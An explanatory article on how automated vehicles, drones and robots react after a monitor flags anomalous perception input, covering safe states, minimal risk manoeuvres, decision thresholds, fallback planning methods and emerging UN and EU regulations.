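# How automated vehicles, aircraft and robots should react after detecting an anomalous input

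## What is a safe state?

A safe state is a condition that a machine can reach and hold in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. For example, a lift is in a safe state when it is standing at a floor with its doors open. Automated cars, aircraft and robots need a safe state for when their designers can no longer vouch for normal operation. These machines sense their surroundings with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning, and many of them interpret the readings with models trained on examples. Such a model can fail badly on data unlike its examples, so developers add a monitor, which is software or hardware that checks whether an input, or the system's use of it, looks abnormal. A detection event is the moment when the monitor raises an alarm. The fallback is the manoeuvre, simpler controller or person that takes over when normal operation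 is no longer trustworthy.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h when its monitor flags the images from the front camera as abnormal. The cause could be mud on the lens, low sun, an overturned lorry unlike anything in the training images, or a person on a bridge aiming a laser at the camera. The images may even be harmless and the monitor wrong. The monitor raises the same alarm in each case, so the alarm alone doesn't identify the cause.

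A detector's output also does not show whether a vehicle should brake or drive on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) expect a detector to provide at least a yes-or-no classification and ideally an uncertainty score. They treat the response as a separate part of the design, in which developers decide beforehand what the system does immediately, how to assess the alert, and how to fix the underlying problem.

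Braking to a stop on a motorway takes time and leaves the car as an obstacle to other traffic. From 100 km/h, at a moderate deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres to stop. It must stay in its lane throughout, and to do so it may rely on the same camera that produced the anomalous input. Harder braking shortens the distance but gives the driver behind less time to react.

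### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Three terms describe what happens to a machine's function after a fault. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a safe state, a fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system continues to perform its function in full. However, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that many publications on automated vehicles use these terms without defining them. Among those that define "fail-operational", some mean a system that continues as normal and others mean one that keeps a core function working just long enough to stop the vehicle.

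Stolte and colleagues use two quantities to distinguish the cases. For a combination of faults *f*, the operability *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides its function, they then compare its available performance *p*ₐ with its nominal performance *p*ₙ, the level engineers expect of a fault-free system.

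| Term | Condition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ | A laptop keeps working on its battery when the plug falls out |
| Fail-degraded | *o*(*f*) = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙ | A car with an engine fault finishes the trip slowly in "limp-home" mode |
| Fail-safe | *o*(*f*) = 0 | A kettle that has boiled dry switches itself off |
| Fail-unsafe | *o*(*f*) = −1 | An iron with a broken thermostat keeps heating |

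The same fault can lead to different labels for a component and for the system that contains it. In one example from the taxonomy, a steering system has no mechanical link to a steering wheel, and two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels together. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism cuts its torque to zero, so motor A is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply all the specified torque, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. Each label holds only for the faults that the engineers considered, and a single combination of faults that they missed is enough to invalidate the claim that a whole system is fail-safe.

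This vocabulary was developed to describe failures, but an input can be abnormal even when nothing has failed. The car-industry standard ISO 26262, as quoted in FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines a safe state as an operating mode "in case of a failure". Stolte and colleagues drop that condition and require only that the system pose no unreasonable risk. Their definition therefore covers cases where a camera works perfectly but records something nobody planned for. The "fail-" terms fit such cases less well because they assume an adequate specification and a full account of the technology's limits.

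### Levels of automation and the minimal risk condition

The common vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The document describes automation and imposes no requirements. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day.

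At Level 3 on SAE's scale, the automated driving system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but a fallback user in the vehicle must take over when the system issues a request. The user may look away from the road but must remain able to respond. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must perform the fallback by itself, so a person in the car is a passenger and may be asleep.

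When a trip cannot or should not continue, the goal is a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which may be braking in the current path or a longer drive out of traffic or even back to the depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) paraphrased the MRC as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, which would include, for example, using hazard lights.

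In SAE's examples, the reaction depends on who is available to drive. When a camera fault keeps a Level 1 steering aid from detecting lane markings reliably, it displays a message and switches off at once, because a driver is already in charge. A Level 3 system with a failed radar slows down and drives on for several seconds while it asks the fallback user to take over. A Level 4 system that loses a computing module switches to a redundant one and uses it to reach an MRC. A vehicle may also have a last resort outside the ADS, which SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy. The vehicle then stops in its path if a Level 3 user never responds or if a catastrophe has left the ADS unable to control it.

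### From alarm to recovery

An alarm leads to a decision, then a reaction, then an end state. The decision depends on how credible the alarm is and what the vehicle can still do. The reaction carries out that decision. The end state is the vehicle's situation after the reaction, such as being parked or under a human driver's control. Recovery is the return from the end state to ordinary driving.

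Many alarms never lead to a stop. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway system whose operational design domain (ODD) requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the system uses other sensors, a digital map or the path of the car ahead until they reappear. When the lines later fade again and stay faint, the system prompts the fallback user to take over. The input is much the same both times, but the system responds differently because the second fade lasts longer.

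The available reactions form a ladder, from those that leave normal operation almost intact to those that end it:

1. More caution: the vehicle slows down, leaves a larger gap or postpones an overtaking manoeuvre.
2. Degraded operation: it continues under a firm restriction, such as a lower top speed, or without the suspect sensor.
3. Handover: a fallback user takes the controls, or remote staff help. In remote assistance they supply information or permission while the ADS keeps driving; in remote driving they steer and brake themselves.
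4. A verified fallback controller: a simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers have checked in advance, replaces the one in doubt.
5. A stop: the vehicle pulls over, or brakes where it is.
6. Power removal: the machine cuts the energy to its motors, a common last step for industrial robots.

The steps often overlap. The Level 3 car with the failed radar slows down while handing over control. In another of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car with a faulty brake caliper corrects for its pull to the left and drives on slowly until it can stop. A higher step is not necessarily safer, and the last two do not apply to an aircraft in the air.

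Recovery has received the least attention. Kröger and Brettin (2026) observe in *Automated vehicles* that most publications on the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) stop once the vehicle is stationary, although somebody must then decide whether it may rejoin traffic, should drive elsewhere in a degraded mode or has to wait for a tow. Under the EU rules they cite, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition (MRC) only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone.

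### The same stop in three places

Suppose the car with the doubtful camera brakes to a halt in its path. In a car park this is close to ideal, because the stopped car is at worst a nuisance. Other vehicles are moving at perhaps 10 km/h, their drivers expect cars to stop without warning, and the stopped car's occupants can get out and walk away.

In a tunnel, the same manoeuvre leaves the car in a confined space, often without a shoulder, with traffic closing up behind it. Satellite positioning does not work there, and the radio link to remote staff may be poor, so outside help is harder to get. If smoke triggered the alarm, stopping also leaves the passengers in the smoke.

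A motorway lane is worse still in one respect, because the other traffic is moving faster. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 100 km/h has a hundred times the energy of the same car at 10 km/h. Kröger and Brettin rate a stop in a motorway traffic lane as usually unsafe and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place. They rate a stop on an urban or rural road as less critical because the difference in speed is smaller. Their ranking is an illustration based on reasoning rather than measured crash rates, but the argument about speed is hard to dispute.

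Whether a car can drive on to a better spot before stopping depends on what is wrong with it. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023) contrasts a motorway car with a minor sensor fault, which can move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, with a slow urban shuttle whose forward lidar is damaged, for which an immediate halt might be right. The shuttle cannot detect what is ahead, and stopping from low speed carries little risk. The decision is harder for a fast vehicle that has lost most of its sensing. Moving a car that has already stopped is also dangerous. Kröger and Brettin mention that a remote operator's connection could drop halfway, that a defective vehicle could swerve into the next lane, and that other drivers may have assumed it would stay put. They conclude that the operator sometimes has only two options, both unacceptable.

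An MRC is therefore not the same as a safe state, although some standards have equated them. Stolte and colleagues point out that the MRC is the condition a vehicle's safety mechanism brings it to, and that the remaining risk may still exceed the accepted threshold. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies the distinction to remotely driven vehicles that lose their connection. The draft UN regulation on automated driving, which the United Nations (2026) circulated to governments on 30 July, uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". However, SAE noted in a proposal that appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and does not define "unsafe place".

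Whether a state is safe depends on time as well as place. A quiet hard shoulder may be safe when the car arrives but become dangerous when traffic builds up. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if the only stop available on a stretch of road is unacceptable, perhaps the ODD should exclude that stretch, however well the car can drive it.

### Three causes behind one alarm

The flagged camera image could come from a sensor fault, a rare scene or an attack. Hodge and colleagues give examples of faults that shift a system's data away from what its model learned: a camera that produces blurred pictures, a worn mounting that vibrates, and a software module that reports temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. Such faults won't clear up as the vehicle drives on, so it should stop relying on the affected sensor, use the others if they suffice, and head for a workshop or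 a place to stop.

When the anomaly is a rare scene, the equipment may be working properly. Hodge and colleagues give two examples using traffic signs. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe is outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), and the car should not be operating there. An uncommon European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside the ODD but beyond what the model has learned, and the car will pass it in a few seconds. Switching off the camera would discard good data in either case. A person can often interpret the scene at a glance. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

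Both of these responses are less effective against an attacker. Cross-checking against a second sensor helps less if the attacker can deceive that one too, and waiting for the scene to pass doesn't help if the attacker is following the car. The attacker may also want the car to stop, and a car that halts promptly and predictably makes that easier.

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), including hardware faults, flash ice, fog banks, cyberattacks and passenger behaviour, and they think the reason should determine what happens next. An operator may have time to identify the reason after the car has stopped, but at 28 metres a second the car has to start reacting without knowing it. This favours a first step that does little harm whatever the cause, such as slowing gradually while comparing the camera with the radar.

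## How strongly should a vehicle react when it doubts what it perceives?

The car on the motorway must choose a reaction before anyone knows what set off the alarm. A standard method from decision theory is to estimate the harm of each reaction if the alarm is real and if it is false, weight the two harms by their probabilities, and choose the reaction with the lowest total. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, meaning that there is a problem that would matter if the car drove on as before. If a reaction causes harm *R* when the alarm is real and *F* when it is false, its expected harm is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

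The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a car on a fast road.

| Reaction | Harm if real | Harm if false | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Slow down | 30 | 1 | 1 + 29*p* |
| Stop in lane | 10 | 8 | 8 + 2*p* |

Slowing beats continuing once *p* exceeds 1/71, or about 1.4%. Stopping beats slowing only above 7/27, or about 26%. Between those values the car should slow down, even though the alarm is probably false. At *p* = 5%, for example, 19 alarms in 20 are false, yet the expected harm is 2.45 for slowing, 5 for continuing and 8.1 for stopping.

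The value of *p* depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common real problems are. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of real problems and for 1% of harmless scenes. If one scene in 1,000 contains a real problem, *p* after an alarm is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, and the car should slow down. In fog, where perhaps one scene in 100 contains a real problem, *p* after the same alarm is about 48%, and the car should stop. Slowing down also gives the car time to improve the estimate. If radar and camera readings are ten times more likely to conflict when the problem is real, a conflict raises *p* from 8% to about 47%.

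The method's main weakness is that the harms are hard to measure and vary by place, but only their ratios matter. The threshold between two reactions is the extra harm the stronger one causes if the alarm is false, divided by the sum of that extra harm and the harm it prevents if the alarm is real. In a car park, a needless stop might cause a harm of 1 instead of 8, and stopping would then be better than slowing at any *p* above zero.

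### Speed and trusted sight distance

"Slow down" needs a number. A reasonable rule is that the car must be able to stop within the distance *d* over which it still trusts its perception. At speed *v*, it covers *vt* during its reaction time *t*. Braking at a constant deceleration *b* then takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*b*). The condition is therefore:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*, or equivalently *v* ≤ −*bt* + √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*)

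With *t* = 0.5 s and *b* = 6 m/s², a car with a trusted distance of 120 metres can drive at about 126 km/h. If the trusted distance shrinks to 50 metres, the limit falls to about 78 km/h. Bad weather often both shortens the trusted distance and lengthens the stopping distance. Hodge and colleagues note that abnormal data can come from more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and rain also makes the road slippery. If *b* drops to 3 m/s², the limit at 50 metres is only about 57 km/h.

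The formula assumes that whatever lies beyond the trusted distance is standing still, so it isn't enough when a road user may emerge from behind a parked lorry. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions with hidden road users that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reported to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. A city bus hid a car in October 2023, a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024, and a stopped SUV hid a turning vehicle in April 2024. The injuries were minor.

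Nyberg and colleagues' planner tracks every position that a hidden but law-abiding road user could occupy and works out where each could be a moment later. It then plans for two futures, including an optimistic one in which visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges. The car may follow the optimistic plan only while it can still avoid anyone who might emerge. The planner also accounts for what the car will see later. If the car edges forward and nobody appears, some hiding places must be empty, so it can brake less. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation and assumed perfect perception of everything in the line of sight. An alarm about an anomalous input undermines that assumption. A natural extension would be to treat any region where the car's perception is in doubt as if it were hidden.

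### Longer gaps, discounted sensors and simpler perception

A car should leave a longer gap when it is unsure what the vehicle ahead is doing. If it needs one extra second to be sure that the vehicle is braking, the gap at 100 km/h must grow by 28 metres.

When only one sensor is in doubt, the car can give it less weight. A common way to combine two distance measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the less certain one counts less. Suppose the camera puts an obstacle at 50 metres and the radar at 54, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The combined estimate is 52 metres. If the car responds to an alarm by tripling the camera's standard deviation, the camera's weight falls from a half to a tenth and the estimate moves to 53.6 metres. The camera still contributes, which is useful if the alarm was false.

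A stronger step is to exclude the sensor, or to stop using learned perception altogether. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) proposes an architecture that can do both. Several learned models, each using different sensors, produce lists of nearby objects. A function monitor compares the lists within a safe zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one model disagrees with the majority by more than a set tolerance, a voter excludes its list when combining them.

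When a second monitor detects a scene unlike the training data, the architecture switches to a path that uses no machine learning. This path groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules of size and shape, which label rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car gets less information about its surroundings this way, but engineers can inspect the rules.

The team tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model assigned it no class, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, the voter could not determine by majority which one was wrong. In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car made another emergency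 stop. After the team retrained the model on the recorded scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm, leaving the ordinary driving software to avoid the person.

Both tests ended in a stop, so neither demonstrated the milder reactions. Aslam and colleagues say they have not yet validated the switch to the rule-based path. It is also unclear whether rules that identify pedestrians by a cylindrical shape would detect someone lying down.

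### Planning that keeps a safe branch open

A fallback is useful only if the vehicle can still reach it when the alarm comes. Model predictive control (MPC) is a method in which a controller plans the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, extend it so that a fallback is always within reach:

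1. Engineers define a recovery set, which contains states where the machine stays safe without learned perception. A drone on the ground in an empty field is one example.
2. At every time step, the controller computes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the neural network, such as wheel speed.
3. The two plans must begin with the same action.
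4. If there is no alarm, the controller carries out that action and plans again. If there is one, it continues with the fallback plan from the previous step.

The method depends on the third condition, which requires the ordinary plan's next move to also be the first move of a valid fallback. That way, the vehicle still has a fallback after each step it takes without an alarm. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down and kept a landing spot on the near side within reach until it found a plan for landing on the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone came down on the road.

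Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They trained its neural network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway every time. The team then made braking to a stop the fallback, using 100 runs to calibrate the alarm and 900 to test the whole system. At a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have failed, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

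The method misses a perception fault with probability at most δ + 1/(*n* + 1), where δ is the chosen tolerance and *n* is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. This bound holds only while the weather and other conditions follow the same distribution as in calibration. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after a fault, so a passing shower would end the trip. Controllers verified in advance can offer firmer bounds on the switch itself.

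Planning can also fail because the computer runs out of time. For that case, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes three substitutes: the latest safe intermediate result of the current calculation, a part of the previous plan that is still valid, or a separate trajectory that stops the car.

### Language models that choose a fallback

All these methods need engineers to list the fallbacks and dangers in advance. A language model has broader knowledge and may identify, for instance, a burning roof as an unsafe place for a drone to land, but it responds slowly.

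*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, an early attempt to work around the delay, built for drones. A small model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from past uneventful flights, which takes about 0.03 seconds. If none of them is similar, AESOP sends the description to a large language model, which chooses between continuing and one of several fallbacks. In the meantime, the drone flies so that it can still reach every one of those fallbacks, which usually requires slowing down.

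In all 500 simulated scenarios, a drone using AESOP reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's response delay did so in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a fallback only after the alarm did so in 15%. However, the simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds, while GPT-4 took nearly 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. AESOP's success rate also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right landing area. In a separate test on written scenarios, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

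*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing places in the drone's camera image, which takes about six seconds, and another lists nearby dangers, such as high temperature or people at work. When an alarm comes, the drone compares the objects around each route with that list in about 0.01 seconds and computes a path in about 1.3 seconds. In 1.3 seconds, a car at 78 km/h would travel 28 metres.

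In a simulated city with people, fire engines and traffic cones on some of the roofs, FORTRESS found and followed a safe plan in more than 90% of cases. In the rest, every roof was unsafe. Its judgement of danger was less reliable on a real walking robot in a room under construction, where the best of three text models in the main comparison detected 82% of the unsafe situations and another detected 51%. Ganai and colleagues also limit the method to fixed goals and fixed safety distances, so it can't yet plan a merge into moving traffic.

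*AutoAgent0* (2026) applies the idea to cars. An existing driving model proposes trajectories, and a rule-based verifier checks them against a separately produced picture of the scene. If the verifier rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses among 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Conventional software turns the choice into candidate trajectories, which the verifier also checks. If it rejects them, the vision-language model receives the reasons and chooses again, and the car brakes if nothing passes.

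In tests on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards, the system raised the share of successful routes from 63.4% to 83.4% for a driving model called SparseDriveV2, and from 85.0% to 90.3% for the stronger BridgeDrive. But the simulator was paused while the language model worked. The median request took 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 with Opus 5 and 8.9 with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. At 78 km/h, that car would travel about 95 metres in 4.4 seconds, nearly twice the 50 metres it has to stop in. The results therefore show that the system can choose good manoeuvres, but not that it could do so fast enough in moving traffic.

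### Phantom braking and the cost of overreaction

Phantom braking is sudden braking when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. These cars had driver assistance, so a driver could override the brakes. The number of complaints also doesn't show how often the braking happened per kilometre. Even a very good monitor would cause such events if every alarm led to hard braking. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 100,000 raises a false alarm about every three hours.

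*AutoAgent0* gives some idea of how much caution reduces driving performance. It tested several kinds of runtime protection around SparseDriveV2, running each once on 160 Fail2Drive routes. The driving score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions.

| Protection | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Braking when a safe-distance rule is broken | 69.5 | 55.6% |
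| MPC that changes only the speed | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Slowing when the driving model is uncertain | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted for cars | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

Slowing under uncertainty barely changed the driving score but cut the success rate by more than a quarter. Some of that loss may come from stalled cars rather than crashes. In one example, the speed-only controller braked for an obstacle and then stayed stopped until time ran out. The comparison also has a weakness, because the developers of the best-performing system adapted and tuned the systems it was compared with.

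Another of their experiments separates safety from progress more clearly. When they added only the verifier, with braking as the sole response to a rejected plan, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. Giving the car a better picture of the scene reduced collisions to 0.050 and raised success to 74.0%. Allowing it to manoeuvre around obstacles raised success again, to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a collision is relative to a blocked road, and the expected-harm table depends on the same judgement.

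### Can a mild reaction hide a worsening fault?

The main objection to mild reactions is that they let a vehicle keep driving while a fault gets worse. A car that slows slightly for a dirty lens may drive on for an hour as the dirt spreads, and nobody may notice until the car can no longer find the hard shoulder. Traces from *AutoAgent0* give this objection some support. In one, the uncertainty monitor would slow the car only after three warnings in a row, but the warnings were intermittent and the car hit a pedestrian. In another, Qwen3.5-9B crept forward, swerved and crept forward again behind a blockage it had misinterpreted, until the run ended with a collision and a timeout.

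These cases count against mild reactions that ignore earlier alarms and have no time limit. The car should keep updating the expected-harm calculation, because each further alarm should raise *p* and the harm of continuing grows as the car loses the means to stop safely. A car that slows at 8% should therefore stop if further evidence raises *p* above 26%, or earlier if it is about to lose its last good route to a safe place. Fallback-safe MPC applies the second rule by never taking a step that leaves no fallback. In the same set of traces, GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern with a good outcome. It misjudged the motion of a blocking vehicle, but it first braked and waited, saw that the vehicle was not moving, and then drove around it. The car can also record every alarm, as the Connected Dependability Cage does, and report it to the operator so that the fault does not go unnoticed.

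A car that slows for no visible reason may also confuse other drivers, but a stop is worse in this respect. If the car slows from 126 to 78 km/h, a vehicle behind it that keeps its speed closes in at 48 km/h, compared with 126 km/h if the car had stopped. A crash at the lower closing speed involves about a seventh of the energy. The slow car is exposed for longer, though, because faster traffic keeps approaching it until it leaves the road. The car should slow gradually, use its hazard lights and, if the lens has not cleared by the next exit, leave the motorway there.

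## How does an automated car bring itself to a stop?

If the car on the motorway determines that it should not continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The main standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024), applies to light vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5. It lists three events that can lead to the manoeuvre: a failure in the automated driving system (ADS) or elsewhere in the vehicle, a risk of leaving the operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 3 user who doesn't take over when asked.

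The standard does not cover the decision to start the manoeuvre. ISO explains that there are many possible causes and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Each manufacturer must therefore decide whether a doubtful camera image justifies stopping the car.

Under the standard, an ADS that has started an MRM cannot return to normal driving automatically, so if a false alarm triggers an MRM, the car will come to a complete stop unless a person takes over. This is another reason to try milder reactions first, since a car that has only slowed down can speed up again when the alarm clears. ISO also reserves the MRM for cases where the ADS can't keep driving, and a temporary stop within the ODD, such as waiting for a heavy shower to pass, does not count as one.

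### From trigger to standstill

The ADS first checks which of its parts still work and what the surrounding traffic is doing, then chooses a type of stop that suits both. It slows the car and signals its status to the occupants and other road users. Ordinary collision avoidance keeps running, so the car can still brake harder if something appears in its path. Once the car is stationary, a separate function holds it there.

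The aim is to stop as safely, rather than as quickly, as possible. A car on a motorway braking at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) takes about 7 seconds to stop and travels about 97 metres (27.8² / (2 × 4)).

Braking twice as hard would halve both figures, but it would endanger the traffic behind. Suppose the driver behind is also travelling at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², that driver needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs about 58 metres, slightly more than a two-second gap.

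### Straight stop, in-lane stop and shoulder stop

The simplest type is the straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering to follow the lane. It needs working brakes and enough stability to avoid veering, so it remains possible when the car can no longer locate its lane. On a bend, however, the car can leave its lane. If the curve has a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that goes straight for 97 metres ends up 97² / (2 × 1,000), or about 4.7 metres, to the side of its original path. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a typical motorway lane, which is about 3.5 metres wide, would cross the line after 40 metres, while still travelling at about 76 km/h.

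In an in-lane stop, the car steers along its lane while it brakes, so it needs working steering and an estimate of the lane's position that stays reliable for the full 7 seconds. The car can make this estimate without a camera. ISO's definition of a lane boundary covers painted markings and, where none are visible, other references such as a digital map, magnetic markers or crash barriers. A car with mud on its front camera could still hold its lane by using lidar to measure its distance from a barrier.

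Stopping on the road shoulder takes the car out of the traffic lane. The car must find the shoulder, check that it is empty, and look behind for vehicles that might be moving into the same space. It may also need engine power to reach a suitable spot. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to leave time for all this, it takes about 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop, so it depends on its remaining sensors for twice as long.

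A car that leaves its traffic lane before stopping ends up in a much better place. If a lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, a car that blocks it for 20 minutes forces about 400 of them to stop or steer round it. The 2024 standard sets detailed requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest types of stop, the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

The standard also allows the type of stop to change during the manoeuvre. Suppose the car is braking at 2 m/s² as it heads for the shoulder and loses its rear radar after 5 seconds. It can no longer check for traffic beside and behind it, but it can still detect its lane, so it should change to an in-lane stop. By then it has slowed to 64 km/h, and braking at 4 m/s² it needs another 4.4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If it then loses track of the lane as well, it can only stop in a straight line. Changing from an in-lane stop to a shoulder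 stop makes sense when a gap opens in slow traffic, but the car then has to rely on more of its sensors shortly after something has gone wrong with them.

### What the regulations require

Four legal texts cover the manoeuvre, and they differ in how closely they prescribe it.

| Text | Vehicles covered | Status | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with automated lane keeping (Level 3) | In force since 2021 | In its original form, a stop in the lane, aiming for at most 4 m/s² |
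| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in car parks | In force, consolidated in March 2026 | A stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash |
| UN Regulation 185 | Vehicles with an ADS | Draft, with objections open until late January 2027 | A mitigated risk condition, with no prescribed place |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Vehicles with an ADS | Established in June 2026, national adoption to follow | A mitigated risk condition, with no prescribed place |

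The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition", but it defines the minimal risk condition (MRC) only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A stop in a motorway lane could therefore meet the definition of the condition but not that of the manoeuvre.

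If the vehicle has stopped in a bad place, the regulation allows an operator, on board or remote, to ask the ADS to move it to a better place nearby. The ADS does the driving, using whatever capability remains, at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed, moving 50 metres takes 30 seconds.

The vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted for the two newest texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two because countries belong to two different treaties. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that timing does not apply to Regulation 185. The United Nations circulated the draft of that regulation on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's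 parties object within six months.

According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for writing all or part of Regulation 26 into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

Both texts leave much to the manufacturer. At a session recorded in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on audited safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks. Some numerical values do appear. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters proposed a deceleration of 4 m/s² in the part of an annex that also covers the fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

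### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In 2020, a UN working group chose "minimal" over "minimum" in the term "minimal risk manoeuvre", according to UNECE's *FRAV status report* (2020), because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best solutions available. "Minimum" would have implied the lowest possible risk. The 2026 texts go further. According to UNECE, one of the last edits to Regulation 185 replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

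The new word is more accurate, because to mitigate a risk is to reduce it, and the older definitions required only that. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, makes the same criticism of "minimal", because the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. However, the new name makes it easier to accept a poor stopping place, since almost any controlled stop mitigates some risk.

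According to a proposed passage for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulations specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. The vehicle should be fully stopped, with its parking brake and perhaps its hazard lights on. It could, for example, stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

Other proposals would set a stricter standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objects to draft wording that would have let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard. Under SAE's version, any feature that leaves its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. ISO is more permissive and accepts that a minimal risk manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for instance by stopping in a lane, if this reduces the risk.

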